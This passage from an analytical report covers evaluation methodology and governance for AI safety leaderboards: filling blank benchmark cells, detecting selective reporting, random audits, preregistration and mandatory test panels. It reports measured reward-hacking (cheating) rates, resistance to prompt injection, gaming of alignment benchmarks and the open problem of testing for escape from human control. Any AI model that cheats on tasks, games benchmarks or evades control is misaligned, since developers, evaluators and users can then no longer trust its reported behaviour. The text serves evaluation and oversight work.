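If s is 2 points, the best choice narrows the 95% interval from ±5.8 points to ±4.1. Testing A on benchmark 1 would also give A and D a test in common, but D's estimate would still depend on a single score.

The values in the table come from a general formula:

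new variance = old variance − c² / (v + s²)

Here v is the variance of the fit's prediction for the blank cell, and c is the covariance between that prediction and the difference the analyst wants to estimate. For D on benchmark 4, v is 2.30s² and c is 1.91s² (ignoring its sign), which gives 2.18 − 1.91²/3.30 ≈ 1.08. A test is therefore most useful when its result is hard to predict and has a large effect on the comparison. D's score on benchmark 2 is slightly easier to predict because benchmarks 1 and 2 share two other models, B and C, while benchmarks 1 and 4 share only B.

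Each extra test reduces the variance less than the one before. Testing D on both benchmarks 3 and 4 lowers the variance to 0.75s², with the first test removing 1.11s² and the second 0.33s².

An analyst who cares about the whole ranking can choose the test that most reduces the average variance across all six pairs. Testing D on benchmark 3 or 4 is again the best choice, lowering the average from 1.39s² to 0.95s². Benchmark 2 lowers it to 0.96s², so it would be the better choice if it were slightly cheaper. If the table is split into disconnected pieces, a test that joins them should usually come first.

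### Choosing a test for bias

The formula does not account for why a cell is blank. An analyst worried about selective reporting should start with cells that a developer had reason to withhold, which can be identified by the same signs that justify penalising a blank. Hard tests are also good candidates, because a low score on one looks worse to readers who ignore its difficulty. For D, this favours benchmark 4, which is also one of the two best choices for precision.

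Suppose an outsider runs the missing test and D scores 56, when the fit had predicted 68. With s at 2 points, the gap between the predicted and actual score has a standard error of 2 × √3.30 ≈ 3.6 points, so a 12-point miss is 3.3 standard errors. Noise alone would cause a miss that large about once in 1,000 tests.

One outside test nearly settles whether D deserves second place, which the published scores couldn't do. It shows that D's estimated average of 82 was too high, but it doesn't prove that D's developer hid anything. D might be unusually good at benchmark 1, and its developer might never have run the others.

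There are at least three ways to use the new score:

| Method | D's average | D's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Add the 56 and refit | 75.9 | 3 |
| Also lower D's two remaining predictions by 12 points | 73 | 4 |
| Use the 56 and ignore the 94 | 70 | 4 |
| True value | 72 | 4 |

Refitting still puts D just above C, at 74.7, because the fit gives the developer's chosen result the same weight as the outsider's. Ignoring the 94 removes the developer's choice from D's estimate but raises the variance of A's lead over D from 1.08s² to 1.66s². Lowering the other predictions uses both scores and comes closest here, but it assumes that benchmark 4 is typical of D's blanks. That is questionable when the analyst picked benchmark 4 because it looked suspicious.

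### Auditing a random sample of blanks

A random sample avoids this problem. Suppose a table has 1,000 blanks that outsiders could fill, and an auditor picks 25 at random and runs those tests. The scores average 5 points below the predictions, and the shortfalls have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is 10/√25 = 2 points, so the average shortfall across all 1,000 blanks is probably between about 1 and 9 points. An analyst can use that range in the tipping-point calculation instead of relying on judgement to decide what shortfall is plausible.

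The shortfall also reflects innocent causes, such as developers skipping tests that don't suit their models. To separate hiding from other causes, an auditor would have to compare blanks with different reason codes. Estimating how selective each developer is would also take far more tests, because with only four audited blanks per developer, each estimate would have a standard error of 5 points.

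An auditor can combine random and targeted testing by giving suspicious blanks a higher chance of selection. For example, each suspicious blank might have a 50% chance and every other blank a 5% chance. With inverse-probability weighting, each suspicious blank selected then counts twice and each other blank selected counts 20 times. The weights are reliable because the auditor sets the probabilities and doesn't have to guess how a developer decided what to publish.

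Random audits may also discourage developers from hiding bad results. If a developer withholds three bad results and an auditor has a 20% chance of running each missing test, the auditor has a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of finding at least one. The auditor should draw the sample after the model's release, so that the developer can't prepare for the chosen tests. But audits can't find privately tested variants of a model, because those variants leave no missing tests to sample.

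### Leaderboards that run their own tests

Some organisations run the missing tests themselves, as Stanford CRFM did for HELM Safety. Two new public leaderboards of this kind launched on 1 December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is from Gray Swan, an AI security company that writes its own benchmarks and keeps the test items private. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving refusals more weight.

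| | Gray Swan | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 17, written by its own researchers | Four public tests and one of its own |
| Models | 78, with 54 on the chemical and biological misuse tests and 20 on the reward-hacking test | 56 |
| Who chooses the risks | Its own researchers | Artificial Analysis, with advice from industry partners |
| Main gaps | Many models lack results on many of the tests | Data protection, bias, deception and sycophancy |

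The tracker is broad but has many gaps. Only 26% of its models have a result for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task). GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, while three other new models have eight or nine each. The Safety Index is narrower, but its score combines the same five tests for every model, so its table should have few or no blanks.

The tracker's blanks are probably less misleading than those in a table of developers' own results, because Gray Swan decides what to run and promises to publish every result. They still matter, though, because different models do well on different tests. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that those two companies' models had the seven lowest rates of reward hacking, while Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection. An analyst who used either result to predict the other would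 make large errors. Some ranks are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan says, according to Faisal, that it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that Gray Swan helps to test models before release. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI also sponsored $300,000 in prizes for one of Gray Swan's contests.

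These ties are a reason for caution, but the results don't look like simple favouritism. OpenAI and Anthropic did best on reward hacking, yet Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, cheating in 62.8% of runs. Customers might still learn from private testing what kinds of problems the public tests check for. Comparing customers with non-customers on another organisation's tests could help check this.

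Artificial Analysis has industry ties too, having developed its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia makes models that safety leaderboards rank. The first version of the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which the partners identified as the most concerning. That avoids arguments about the right answer but leaves out risks where models may differ more.

The index also tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block harmful content. This is a sensible way to measure what someone determined to misuse each model could get from it. It's less useful to a company that plans to add its own filters to an open model.

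The two leaderboards aren't entirely independent. Gray Swan is one of the organisations that supported Artificial Analysis's list of risks, and the five "general risks" on its own tracker match the five areas on that list almost exactly. A risk left off that list could easily be missing from both leaderboards. Both also concentrate on models that outsiders can use, so they provide little information about more powerful models that companies use only internally.

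Other projects balance breadth and completeness differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the nonprofit FAR.AI's ranking of only four models, all tested under identical conditions. Concordia AI's monitoring platform, described in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, tracks models from 15 developers across four kinds of risk.

### Rules that apply before anyone knows the results

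The simplest rule is a fixed panel, a short list of tests that every model must take. If all models take the same k tests, the variance of the difference between any two models is at most 2s²/k. For the four models in the example, a panel of two tests would need eight scores and give every pair a variance of s², compared with an average of 1.39s² from the ten published scores. A panel also prevents developers from choosing which of its results to publish. However, two tests may represent the other benchmarks poorly.

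A second rule is to register evaluations in advance. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. A registry makes unpublished trials visible, as the FDA's records did for the missing antidepressant trials.

An entry in an AI registry could name the model, the benchmark and its version, the settings, the judge and the planned date. The developer would later add the score or explain why there isn't one. If the registry also covered unreleased variants, it would show how many a developer had tried, a number Yang and Chen could only treat as unknown. Existing reporting tools don't serve as such a registry. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their reporting framework, but their *Evaluation Cards* draw on published documents, so the cards leave plans made before a test to separate registries.

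Registration is easier to cheat in AI than in medicine because a developer could run a benchmark in an afternoon, see a good score, and only then register the test. A drug company can't do this secretly with a large trial, which takes years and involves many doctors and patients. Registering a list of tests before training begins would make cheating harder, as would using private test items that only an outside evaluator can run.

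The strictest rule is to report every evaluation, including internal ones. This would solve the problem if developers followed it, but outsiders would need a way to check that they had. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. For now, outsiders have to rely partly on trust when a developer says it has reported everything.

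### What the EU and California require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the riskiest models. Developers that sign it commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, usually with some involvement from independent evaluators, and must send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary of that report.

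California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publicly summarise their assessments of those risks, give the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety.

Neither document names a benchmark that every developer must run or requires a public register of planned tests. Two developers could therefore follow the rules and still publish results that nobody can compare. Naming even two or three shared tests would improve rankings more than asking for longer reports.

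### Objections to mandatory tests

Short prompt tests are cheap, so cost is a weak reason to skip them. Cost is a more serious obstacle to testing agents, because evaluators have to build realistic environments and find people who can attack the agents. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to do this as the work has become more technical. Predicting scores from a few tests can save money, but it can't reveal a hidden result. It is probably best to require cheap tests of every developer and use random audits for expensive ones.

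Access is a bigger obstacle, especially for models that companies use only internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies that do grant access can heavily influence what evaluators study and publish. It recommends standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. These rules would make selective reporting harder, but they don't help if a company refuses access.

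If the details of a result could help people misuse a model, a publisher can usually release the score and keep the prompts and answers private, as Gray Swan does with its test items. But outsiders then can't judge whether the test was any good. Cotra, a researcher at the evaluator METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that others can tell which evaluators are competent. Cotra accepts some limits, and says that METR didn't release the prompts or code behind one of its investigations. A reasonable compromise is to give regulators the full report and the public a redacted one.

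The best objection to a fixed panel is that developers will train their models to pass it. Cotra writes that it is already hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. A high score would then be misleading even if developers published every result. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the items private, replacing them regularly, and checking whether a model does much worse on new items than its rivals do.

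A panel could also lock in bad tests. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and thinks evaluators should focus on producing better evidence before trying to verify companies' safety claims. This is a good reason to start a panel with refusal and prompt-injection tests, which are better understood, and to leave loss of control to open-ended investigations for now.
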